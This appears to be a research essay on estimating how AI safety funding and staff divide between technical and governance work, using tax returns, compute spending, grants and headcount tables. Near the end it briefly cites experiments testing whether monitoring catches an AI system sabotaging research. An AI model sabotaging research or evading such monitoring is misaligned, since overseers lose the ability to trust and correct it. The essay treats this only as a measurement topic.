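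The evaluator *METR* tells donors on its Every.org page that it cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its earlier policy, described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed gifts from individual employees within limits. If other evaluators adopt the stricter rule, AI company staff will have to fund other kinds of work. The effect on the technical share depends on whether the estimator counts evaluations as technical.

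For 2025, undisclosed gifts are somewhat more likely to have made the counted share too high than too low, because some evidence suggests that donors conceal political giving, and most of the Anthropic money had not yet been given out. From 2027 the bias could go either way, and staff donations could easily be large enough to determine its direction.

### Subtracting known grants from a recipient's income

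One way to estimate undisclosed gifts is to start with the charities that receive them. A charity's return includes total contributions from all donors, named or not. Subtracting the grants that funders have published from that total gives an upper limit on undisclosed gifts.

The Center for AI Safety reported $6,658,500 in grants and contributions for 2022. Cause IQ also records a $5,160,000 grant to it from the Good Ventures foundation. If the charity counted the whole grant in 2022, then:

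$6,658,500 − $5,160,000 = $1,498,500

That is 23% of the year's contributions. It is an upper limit on hidden gifts because other funders may have published grants that should also be subtracted, and because it includes small donations even from donors who weren't trying to hide them.

The grant's date is the weak point in this calculation, because Cause IQ identified the grant in July 2024 but doesn't show which year it was for. If it was for 2023, there would be nothing to subtract from the 2022 figure, and the full $6.7 million would be unexplained. If the public copy of Schedule B still shows the amounts, it could settle this without any names, since an entry of exactly $5,160,000 would almost certainly be from Good Ventures. A multi-year award can cause a similar mismatch when the recipient records it all at once and the funder lists yearly payments.

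METR thanks a long list of supporters, including several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and pooled funds, but the list does not break down the $13.6 million it received in 2024. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which combines money from many donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) names six of them, including the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and adds "and more". An estimator who subtracted only grants with a published amount could therefore treat money from well-known foundations as hidden.

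An estimate of the field's undisclosed donations can also mislead if it relies on a single year's tax returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for its work on alignment theory, received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021 and $1.6 million in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

Audited accounts sometimes narrow the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) separates $422,338 in grants and contracts from $173,568 in contributions. Their sum matches the total on the tax return to within a dollar. If every grant came from an institution that publishes its giving, undisclosed gifts made up at most 29% of the total. But a payment from a donor-advised fund could appear under either heading, so that assumption may not hold.

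Subtraction also doesn't show what the money was for. The Center for AI Safety's $1.5 million could have paid for research, training or public advocacy, so the estimator still has to divide it using the organisation's budget. Some recipients have no useful tax return. A project inside a university or another host organisation is included in the host's total, and groups outside the US generally file under other rules.

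### Asking donors and recipients

Researchers can survey donors about what their gifts were for, which tax returns can't settle. They should ask how much each donor paid to charities in a given year, through any route, including how much was for technical work and how much for governance work. Asking only about "giving" would mix pledges, transfers and payments, and a donor might report the same money in two different years.

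Surveying donors is difficult because a few people control most of the money. At the offering price, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged more than five times as much stock as the company's other staff, by TechCrunch's estimate of the staff pledges. If half of Anthropic's employees, about 2,650 people, take part in matching, a survey that reached all of them but none of the founders would still miss most of the pledged money. Donors who value privacy are also the least likely to answer, even when the survey is anonymous.

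Asking recipients may be easier. Each organisation could report one total for donors who don't publish their gifts, divided into technical, governance and other work, without naming anyone. Twenty or thirty large organisations would probably account for much of the money, and they already have to keep these records. Their totals would also exclude money still waiting in donor-advised funds.

### Setting bounds on the missing money

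Without such a survey, an estimator can use the omission formula with a guess at the amount of hidden money and a range for its technical share. The table assumes that 60% of the counted money is technical. The first two rows add hidden money to the bulletin's $566 million for 2025. The third gives a rough picture of a later year by adding the $760 million from the Anthropic example to the bulletin's forecast of $1,852 million for 2026.

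| Hidden money | Part of the new total | True share if hidden money is 0% to 100% technical | True share if it is 40% to 80% technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63 million | 10% | 54% to 64% | 58% to 62% |
| $160 million | 22% | 47% to 69% | 56% to 64% |
| $760 million | 29% | 43% to 72% | 54% to 66% |

The second row uses roughly the fraction left over for the Center for AI Safety. One charity's 2022 accounts can't support an estimate for the whole field, so the row shows only the effect of a gap that size. The last column gives a much narrower range, but it assumes that hidden money doesn't go overwhelmingly to either technical or governance work. That assumption is reasonable when many donors are involved, but poor if one founder made a single very large gift to one side.

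Recipients could narrow these ranges without any change in the law. *Our funding*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists each donation of $70,000 or more with the funder, date and amount, and sometimes the project. Its entry for October 2026 shows $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving for general support. An organisation whose donors want privacy could publish the same list with "anonymous" in place of their names, and estimators would lose almost no useful information.

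## Adding what AI companies and governments spend

Grants and private gifts pay for only part of AI safety work. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and policy staff, and governments run institutes that test models. Their spending belongs in the omission formula too, and it may exceed the total in all the grant databases.

### Putting a price on Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Comparing that figure with grants means converting it to dollars, which requires knowing the company's total spending on compute and how much of it goes to research.

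The total is fairly well documented. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis published by Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that rate. The research part is an assumption. If it is half:

$40 billion × 50% × 6% = $1.2 billion a year

That is more than twice the grants in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025. Suppose there are $550 million of grants, split evenly between technical and governance work. Adding $1.2 billion of technical work raises the technical share from 50% to 84%:

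($275 million + $1,200 million) / ($550 million + $1,200 million) = 84%

Grants and compute spending were both growing very fast, so most of that jump comes from comparing 2025 grants with compute spending from late 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news site, gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion, and safety compute will cost about $861 million. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 grants is $1,852 million. If those grants are split evenly between technical and governance work, the technical share for 2026 is 66%.

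A comparison for 2025 gives almost the same answer. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and fourfold growth each year would put 2025 at about $7 billion. If half of that went to research, and 6% of that half to safety, safety compute would have been about $208 million. Adding this to $550 million of grants gives a technical share of 64%. The 6% figure is from July 2026 and may not have held a year earlier.

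Including Anthropic's safety compute shifts an even split by roughly 15 percentage points when the spending figures come from the same year, and by 34 when they don't. The estimate for 2026 could be somewhat low, because compute spending rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third and may have kept rising.

Prices complicate the conversion too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about half of that quarter's compute bill went on short-term deals, which was unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's filing as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. If it cost twice as much, Anthropic could have bought the same computing at long-term prices for $7.4 billion instead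 of $9.9 billion. The higher figure is right for what the company paid, but an estimator who used it to compare the amount of safety work in different years would mistake part of a price rise for more research.

The 6% is also a share of computing, and safety's share of the cost could differ. Safety researchers may use older, cheaper chips while the largest training runs use the newest ones. If so, multiplying the whole research bill by 6% would overstate the cost of safety compute.

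The filing's figure for future spending is unsuitable for these estimates. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Applying the same two percentages to that figure would give $27 billion of safety work, nearly all of it in future years.

### How much the assumptions matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time, using the 2026 grants and an even split between technical and governance work.

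| Assumption changed | Anthropic's safety compute | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| None ($28.7 billion of compute, half for research, 6% of that for safety) | $861 million | 66% |
| 30% of compute is for research | $517 million | 61% |
| 68% of compute is for research | $1,171 million | 69% |
| Safety work is 3% of research compute | $431 million | 59% |
| Safety work is 12% of research compute | $1,722 million | 74% |
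| Third-quarter spending lasts all year | $1,188 million | 70% |

The safety percentage is the weakest input because it covers only eight days. A company can start or finish a large training run within a month. If safety teams use a steady amount of compute while a new run doubles the total, safety's share falls from 6% to 3% without any change in safety work. Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated on slowing frontier development, though it was referring to all its measurements, not just compute.

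The figure comes from one company, and there is no good reason to apply it to the others. If all other AI companies together spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic, the technical share would be 74%, the same as in the 12% row. Their total could be several times Anthropic's or much less.

The 6% doesn't include pay. Compute made up $9.9 billion of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter, and safety researchers' salaries are part of the other $7.6 billion. Adding those salaries would raise the technical share further. The $7.6 billion also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which an estimator should leave out here.

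EconoTimes reports the 6% without defining safety work, so readers can't tell how Anthropic classified evaluations, or research that makes a model both safer and more useful. It also reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of research compute in the same week. The two categories can overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research, so the percentages shouldn't be added together or treated as alternatives.

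### Safeguards that are also part of the product

AI companies run classifiers, smaller models that check conversations for misuse such as attempts to build a weapon. Classifiers protect the public, but they also protect the companies' reputations and let them sell powerful models to more customers. Fraud detection at a bank has a similar mix of benefits, and hardly anyone would count it as philanthropy or research.

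Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for companies to report their compute that keeps these classifiers apart from research. The proposal is meant to help outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development. It includes an invented disclosure to show the format:

| Use of compute | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
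| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

The two research categories together use 68% of compute. Research with minimal effect on capabilities uses 4%, which is about 6% of the research total (4/68). The classifiers use another 4% of compute. If a company counted them as safety research, it could report a safety share of 11% (8/72), almost twice as large.

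In dollars, the effect is even larger than for research. If Anthropic spent 4% of $28.7 billion on running classifiers, that would be about $1.1 billion, more than the whole estimate for its safety research. Including it would raise the 2026 technical share from 66% to 76%. The 4% is only an example, but a company's everyday safeguards could cost more than its safety research.

The OECD's test for a principal aim, whether the work would have been funded without that aim, seems fair here. A company would probably run some misuse checks even if it cared only about sales and lawsuits. It would be less likely to pay for research into whether future models might deceive their developers. I would therefore list the cost of running safeguards separately from the main figure and count research into better safeguards as technical work.

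Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety, which is a stricter rule than most safety researchers would use. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would probably fall under capabilities. Their other research category could include research that doesn't make models more capable but has nothing to do with safety.

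Under their proposal, a company would log details such as each job's chip type, owner, code and data, and convert hours on different chips into one unit. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company might publish its allocation every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the research that doesn't improve capabilities.

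Those descriptions would be the most useful part for measuring the technical share. Because the company would sample projects in proportion to their compute, someone estimating that share could count how many of the 30 were alignment research, evaluations for governments or something unrelated to safety. If half were alignment research, the typical sampling error would be about nine percentage points. That is large for a single report, but combining a year of reports would reduce it considerably.

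According to the proposal, extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be small enough to check whether capabilities research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but too large to measure a safety category of 4%.

Companies may also start to relabel borderline research as safety once the number matters, for example if they have a quota to meet. EconoTimes says Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as one possible use of compute tracking. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor figures like the 6%, which would help if they also check how Anthropic labels the work.

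### What other companies disclose

Other companies' disclosures are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they measure different things. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. That 20% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6% because it was a share of a fixed amount, and OpenAI's compute kept growing. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a fifth of the original amount would be less than 1% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so the promise isn't evidence of what the company spent.

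Companies also announce money for outside researchers, for example through the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund. An estimator should count this money as grants, not as the companies' internal spending.

### Sorting companies' publications by title

Researchers can compare companies by what they publish, without waiting for them to report their spending. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 posts on Anthropic's blog from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of its publications about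 safety changed over time.

OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data, because people in AI safety generally believe the company devotes more to safety than the other two. Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. However, the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

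The study's largest known gap affects Anthropic. A commenter on a cross-post of the study pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched. For example, if 40 of the 86 posts were about safety (47%), adding 30 missing safety posts would raise the share to 60%. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to the alignment blog over time, that alone could produce a downward trend on the main blog. Finke agreed that a second version should include the missing posts.

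A more basic problem is that companies publish safety research much more readily than research that would help their competitors. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capabilities projects. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications but 10% of its projects. For this reason, another commenter argued that public data can't show what fraction of work on frontier language models is about safety. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published after about six months, but the commenter replied that the companies rarely share them at all.

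DeepMind has the opposite problem. It also does a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its language models and is safe to publish, which adds many papers to its total and lowers its safety share. DeepMind's index lists papers, while the sources for OpenAI and Anthropic are company blogs that also carry announcements, and OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it posts.

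The classification is also rough. Titles rarely show how much work went into a project, and a project that took two people a month counts the same as one that took thirty people a year. Rounding loses information, since a title rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other counts as not being about safety, even though safety is the most likely category. The samples are also small. If a company publishes ten posts in a year and half are about safety, the typical random error is about 16 percentage points.

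Even a perfect version of the study wouldn't show what share of safety work is technical, because its categories don't separate technical safety from governance. A post about a company's safety policy might count as "safety", and one about a proposed law might count as either "safety" or "other". Finke suggests using research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by the number of authors. With a governance category and several years of papers, this method would be a reasonable check on trends within one company, but I wouldn't use it to compare companies or to estimate how much any of them spends.

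The technical share measures what people spend on safety, whether or not the work is effective. One commenter dismissed the question, arguing that none of the companies does safety work that could prevent human extinction. Someone who agrees may want to count the companies' contribution as zero, but they should then apply the same standard to nonprofits and governments.

### Policy teams and political money

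Counting a company's compute but not its policy spending will always raise the technical share, because policy work uses almost no compute. The omitted spending includes policy teams' pay, lobbying and political donations.

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. Adding this donation to the 2026 example lowers the technical share from 66% to 65%. A policy team of 100 people costing $500,000 each (both figures are invented) would lower it by about one more point. Companies would have to spend $861 million on governance, more than 20 times Anthropic's donation, to bring the share back to 50%.

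Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does at least separate the two kinds of work when it describes the company's goals. It has five "pillars". One is about solving the technical problems of AI safety, and another is about making safety a universal practice backed by law. The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. If spending were reported under these headings, the technical and legal pillars would be easy to classify. Work on global stability would still need sorting, since an agreement between countries on AI weapons is governance but help with running elections mostly isn't.

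Lobbying is harder to count. US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter, but a report gives a total and a list of issues without dividing the money between them. A company might lobby on safety testing, copyright, data centre permits and chip exports in the same quarter. Counting the total as AI safety governance would overstate that spending, but only the company knows what share to count.

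Some political spending opposes AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes many state AI laws and favours a single national framework. Its spending shapes how people build and use AI, so it fits a broad definition of governance, but it counts as AI safety governance only if its purpose is to prevent serious harm.

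The table uses $40 million for Public First Action and $100 million for Leading the Future, as if both groups had received the money in 2026. An estimator could handle the two groups in other ways.

| Treatment | Governance money added | Technical share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all political donations | $0 | 66% |
| Count only support for safety rules | $40 million | 65% |
| Count both sides | $140 million | 63% |
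| Subtract the opposition from the support | −$60 million | 67% |

Subtracting opponents' spending from the governance total is the least sensible choice, because the technical share measures resources, and opponents' spending doesn't reduce the number of people working on policy. If opponents outspent safety advocates, the governance total would be negative and the technical share would exceed 100%. Subtracting may seem right to someone who wants to know whether advocates are winning, since $100 million spent against them can cancel out their work.

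Counting both sides can also mislead donors, who might see the total and conclude that safety advocates had plenty of money when most of it belonged to their opponents. The best solution is to count spending whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from AI and list opposing money separately. Stated aims are not always sincere, and a company can benefit from rules that burden its competitors. Supporters of a single national framework may also say it would make AI safer. An estimator can't settle these arguments, but can publish the amounts with each group's position on specific bills.

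The choice matters more if companies' compute is left out. If the table covered only 2026 grants, split evenly between technical and governance work, counting both sides would lower the technical share from 50% to 46%. In either case, the table shouldn't include both Anthropic's $40 million and the spending it pays for at Public First Action.

### Government institutes and regulators

Some published government figures cover an institute's whole budget for a year, while others cover the cost of one research programme over several years. The figures below date from 2024 and 2025, so they are starting points for an estimate, not current budgets.

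| Body | Published figure | Main work related to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | Testing models, research on safeguards, alignment grants |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute | Testing models and developing voluntary standards |
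| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million over several years for its Safeguarded AI programme | Research on mathematical guarantees of safety |

ARIA's programme is the easiest to classify. It funds research meant to make AI systems safer, so it is technical in both method and purpose. An annual total shouldn't include all of its £59 million, which would be about £15 million a year if spread over four years.

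The UK institute is much harder to classify. Its staff run experiments on AI models, so its work is technical by method. But the government set it up to inform its own decisions about AI, so much of the testing is governance by purpose. The tests also help companies fix their models before release, and the institute pays for alignment research at universities. A coder who classifies spending by recipient might count all of this as governance simply because the institute is part of a government department.

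This one institute's budget, about $85 million a year, can noticeably change an estimate based on grants. If $550 million of grants is split evenly, the technical share is 57% when all the institute's money is counted as technical and 43% when it is all counted as governance. With the 2026 total that includes Anthropic's compute, the two shares differ by only three points. The best approach is to divide the budget by activity, counting tests for officials as governance and alignment grants as technical, and to apply the same rule in every country, which *A genealogy of AI safety* did not do.

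The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which worked on measurement and standards long before it worked on advanced AI. Counting the whole agency's budget would greatly overstate spending on AI safety, but counting only the centre's own funding could miss staff and equipment that it borrows from the rest of the agency.

Regulators' budgets rarely isolate AI safety for much the same reason. The EU AI Office enforces rules on the most capable models, but it also promotes the use of AI in European industry. A data protection authority might assign a chatbot investigation to the same lawyers who handle hospital records. An export control agency checks shipments of AI chips along with aircraft parts and chemicals. These agencies can do their jobs without a separate budget for preventing AI disasters.

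The best way to divide such a budget is usually by staff time. Suppose a regulator spends $200 million a year, 4% of its staff time goes to AI, and a quarter of that concerns serious harm from advanced systems. Then $2 million belongs in the governance total. Counting all its AI work would give $8 million, and counting its whole budget would give $200 million. A real regulator could estimate these fractions from its own timesheets or job descriptions.

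Omitting regulators makes the technical share too high because nearly all their work is governance, while omitting research agencies like ARIA makes it too low. An estimator who counts only the institutes with "AI" in their names will probably include most of the government's technical safety work but miss many of the officials who make and enforce the rules.

### Public, company and charitable money in one fund

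Companies, governments and charities sometimes fund the same project, so we can't simply total each group's spending separately and add the results. The UK's Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, is one example. The fund's backers included ARIA and another British public research funder, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. After OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

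The same money from OpenAI could appear in the company's announcement, the fund's total, the institute's list of grants and a university's accounts. Schmidt Sciences also has its own row in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and an estimator may already have counted budgets that include the public funders' contributions. If every contribution were counted once under its source and again in the fund, £27 million, or about $35 million, would be double-counted.

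Counting the money at the recipient avoids this and makes the grants easier to classify. The fund supports work in fields as different as computer science, economics and cognitive science, but it aims to solve the alignment problem, so the grants are technical by purpose. An estimator who labelled them by their immediate source would record them as government spending and might then count them all as governance work.

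Some support comes as computing time instead of cash. Amazon could value a £1 million computing credit at the price it charges customers, even if providing it cost much less. The researcher might otherwise have bought less computing or used a cheaper supplier. It is better to list these credits separately and show the technical share with and without them, especially since a fund for policy research would have little use for them.

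## Counting people who do both kinds of work

Counting people avoids the need to price computing time. But one person can test a model and then brief officials about the result, so anyone making the count needs a rule for dividing staff between technical and governance work.

The simplest rule assigns everyone to their employer's main kind of work. A second goes by each person's main job, and a third by how people divide their working time. Suppose a group that calls itself a technical research organisation has ten staff:

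| Staff | People | Time on technical work | Time on governance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 90% | 10% |
| Evaluation engineers | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| Policy staff | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Operations manager | 1 | 0% | 0% |

If people are counted by employer, all ten are technical and the technical share is 100%. By main job, seven are technical, two are governance and the manager is neither, so the share is 78% with the manager left out. By working time, the group does 5.8 person-years of technical work and 3.2 of governance work in a year, which gives 64%.

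A policy institute with a few engineers would have the opposite error, so some of the errors cancel across the field. How much they cancel depends on whether technical staff do more governance work than governance staff do technical work. If 55% of people have technical jobs and everyone spends a fifth of their time on the other side's work, technical work makes up 53% of the field's time. If governance staff spend only a twentieth of their time on technical work and technical staff still spend a fifth of theirs on governance, the figure is 46%.

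### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Official research statistics have two units for staff. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* has separate definitions for headcount, which is the number of people, and for full-time equivalent (FTE), which measures their work. The usual formula for FTE, as given in UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, a page from the UN's trade and development body, is:

FTE = hours spent on research and development / hours conventionally worked

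A full-time equivalent (FTE) figure is the hours spent on one kind of work divided by the hours in a full-time job over the same period, usually a calendar year. It can be calculated for one person or a group. If a normal year is 1,800 hours, an engineer who spends 900 hours on alignment research, 450 on advising regulators and the rest on recruitment counts as 0.5 FTE of technical work and 0.25 FTE of governance work. In a headcount, the same engineer is one person.

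Headcount and FTE differ most when many people work for only part of the year. If training programmes took 2,000 fellows in a year for three months each, the headcount would be 2,000 but the FTE count only 500. The manual also gives guidance on doctoral students and on contributors who aren't employees. An AI safety count needs rules for both, since an academic on contract to a government institute could otherwise be counted on two staff lists.

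### McAleese's count of the field

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists technical and non-technical organisations in separate tables, with an FTE estimate for each organisation.

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to search for organisations, and received data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. McAleese estimated the number of staff at each organisation by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, then making what the post's discussion calls "an intuitive guess". For non-technical organisations, McAleese also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

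The first version gave 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical FTEs, so 56% were technical. After readers pointed out problems, McAleese changed the totals to 604 and 500, or 55% technical. Both versions leave out 25 technical FTEs at three groups that had closed or stopped technical work in 2024.

McAleese's estimates aren't FTEs in the statistical sense, because nobody recorded any hours. For a small research group, the estimate is close to a count by employer. For a large company, it is closer to a count by main job, because McAleese tried to include only the teams working full time on safety.

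The tables contain a few small errors. In the first version, the technical rows add up to 649 FTEs, not the 645 printed below them, so the active total should have been 624. The corrected rows add up to 629, which matches the revised text, but the table still shows the old total. It also lists 69 organisations, while the text gives 70.

The 45 non-technical rows add up to exactly 489. The revised text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the table below it is still the old one, so readers can't tell which organisations McAleese added. None of these discrepancies changes the technical share by more than about half a percentage point.

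A reader noticed that Apart Research, a technical safety group, had two rows in the first version, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. Deleting the smaller row would have lowered the technical share by 0.4 percentage points, and deleting the larger one would have lowered it by 1.7. McAleese replaced both with a single row of 30.

### What changes when the categories change

Decisions about categories matter much more than the arithmetic. The next table applies several of them to both versions.

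| Treatment | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 56% | 55% |
| Count the three "Evals" organisations as governance | 47% | 46% |
| Leave those three out | 52% | 50% |
| Leave out MATS, Constellation and LISA | 54% | 53% |
| Leave out half the people in university groups on the technical list | 53% | 52% |
| Assign each organisation entirely to its larger side | 59–60% | 58–59% |

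The three organisations labelled "Evals" are METR (31 FTEs), Apollo Research (19) and the UK AI Security Institute (50 on the technical list). Moving just these 100 FTEs to governance lowers the technical share by nine percentage points, which is enough to turn a technical majority into a minority. The same dispute over evaluations also affects the split in grants.

MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) mainly provide training, offices and other support for researchers. They account for 48 technical FTEs. Excluding them, on the view that field-building is neither technical nor governance work, changes the split only slightly.

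University groups are a less obvious problem. The technical table has 15 of them, with about 130 FTEs in total, and many of their members are probably doctoral students. If students made up half of those FTEs, a proportion invented for illustration, leaving them out would lower the technical total by about 65. A consistent count would also leave out students at the policy centres on the other list.

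Six organisations appear in both tables:

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10 until 2024 | 5 |

Dividing an organisation's staff this way is better than giving it a single label. Assigning each of the six entirely to its larger side would have raised the technical share by three or four points, mostly because of the UK institute. But the reason for a division isn't always clear. Epoch AI is labelled "forecasting" on both lists, and the tables don't explain why five of its forecasters are counted as technical and twenty are not.

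"Non-technical" is also a wider category than governance. Of the 489 FTEs in the table, 223 are at organisations labelled "governance", 79 at advocacy groups and 161 at organisations labelled "research". The last group includes policy centres and the funder Open Philanthropy. Removing Open Philanthropy's 15 FTEs and all of Epoch AI's forecasters from the corrected count would raise the technical share from 55% to 56%.

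### How much the guesses matter

Many of the estimates are clearly rounded, since 29 of the 45 non-technical rows are multiples of five. But even if every row were typically wrong by half its value, in random directions, the technical share would typically be wrong by only about three percentage points, because most of the errors would cancel.

Errors in the largest rows matter more. The UK AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's estimate. Using 100 would raise the technical share from 55% to 57%. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, compared with 50 in the table. Counting all 125 would lower the technical share to 51%, though not all of them work on safety.

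### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

The most important objection from readers was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, wrote that much technical safety research happens in academic departments that don't use the label. The researcher estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table, and said that many Chinese groups were missing.

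McAleese agreed that the list was a proxy. It would leave out someone who considers themselves a language model researcher and spends part of their time on alignment. McAleese suggested adding an "other" category for such people. This would improve the total, but the category's technical share would still have to be estimated separately.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's new estimates for earlier years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the current technical count might also be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. The second explanation weakens the reader's argument, because a change of model can raise the figures for 2016 even if the current count leaves no one out.

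People missing from the list could raise or lower the technical share. A reader familiar with social science said the field now has a "gigantic literature" on AI governance. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that more than 300 researchers list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar. Many of them probably work in ordinary university departments. If the list misses 550 FTEs, about half its present total, the true technical share would be 63% if four-fifths of the missing work is technical and 43% if a fifth is.

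Broad institutes create the opposite problem, an overcount of governance staff. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on governance relevant to the most advanced AI. The rest studied other questions in ethics and the humanities. The same person expected a similar overcount at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Counting only a quarter of the staff at each institute would remove 30 non-technical FTEs and raise the technical share to 56%.

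McAleese replied that the centre's number could come down. A common definition would help more than fixing individual rows, because people who study present-day discrimination by AI systems may reasonably consider that safety work too. Estimators need to apply the same definition to technical groups, or it will remove people only from the governance count.

The third difficulty is the inconsistent treatment of companies. Anthropic has 40 FTEs in the technical table and none in the non-technical one, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in both. A reader objected to this, and McAleese promised to include more companies. The four organisations added later may include Anthropic, but the published table doesn't list them.

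If Anthropic's governance staff are still missing from the table, their number can be guessed from the other two companies. The table has one non-technical FTE for every three technical ones at DeepMind, and two for every three at OpenAI. At those ratios, Anthropic would have 13 to 27 governance FTEs, and including them would lower the technical share by about one percentage point.

But the technical figures for companies look low too. One reader was surprised by how few researchers the table listed for Anthropic and DeepMind, and another put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese estimated company staff from their research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that many people might work on safety only some of the time. If Anthropic had 150 technical safety FTEs (an invented figure), the overall technical share would be 59%. Adding only the missing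 governance staff could therefore make the estimate worse.

Nobody seems to have published a newer count that covers both technical and governance staff. Researchers could produce one by searching job data instead of lists of organisations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done this for AI development jobs in the United States. Its researchers trained a classifier to recognise such jobs in postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then used a separate set of employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce.

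This method could find safety researchers in places that McAleese's search missed. It would be worse at separating technical from governance work, since an advertisement for a research engineer might not show whether the tests are for alignment researchers or a regulator. Postings also measure hiring, so a fast-growing team would look larger than a stable one of the same size. CSET avoids that problem by using employee profiles for the second step, but many people describe their work in a single line.

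### Evidence of mixed roles

Public evidence shows that mixed roles exist, but not how common they are. McAleese's table lists all 40 of GovAI's FTEs as non-technical. Yet GovAI researchers did much of the work on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research. These include experiments on whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI system that sabotages research, and measurements of how much less computing a given result requires each year.

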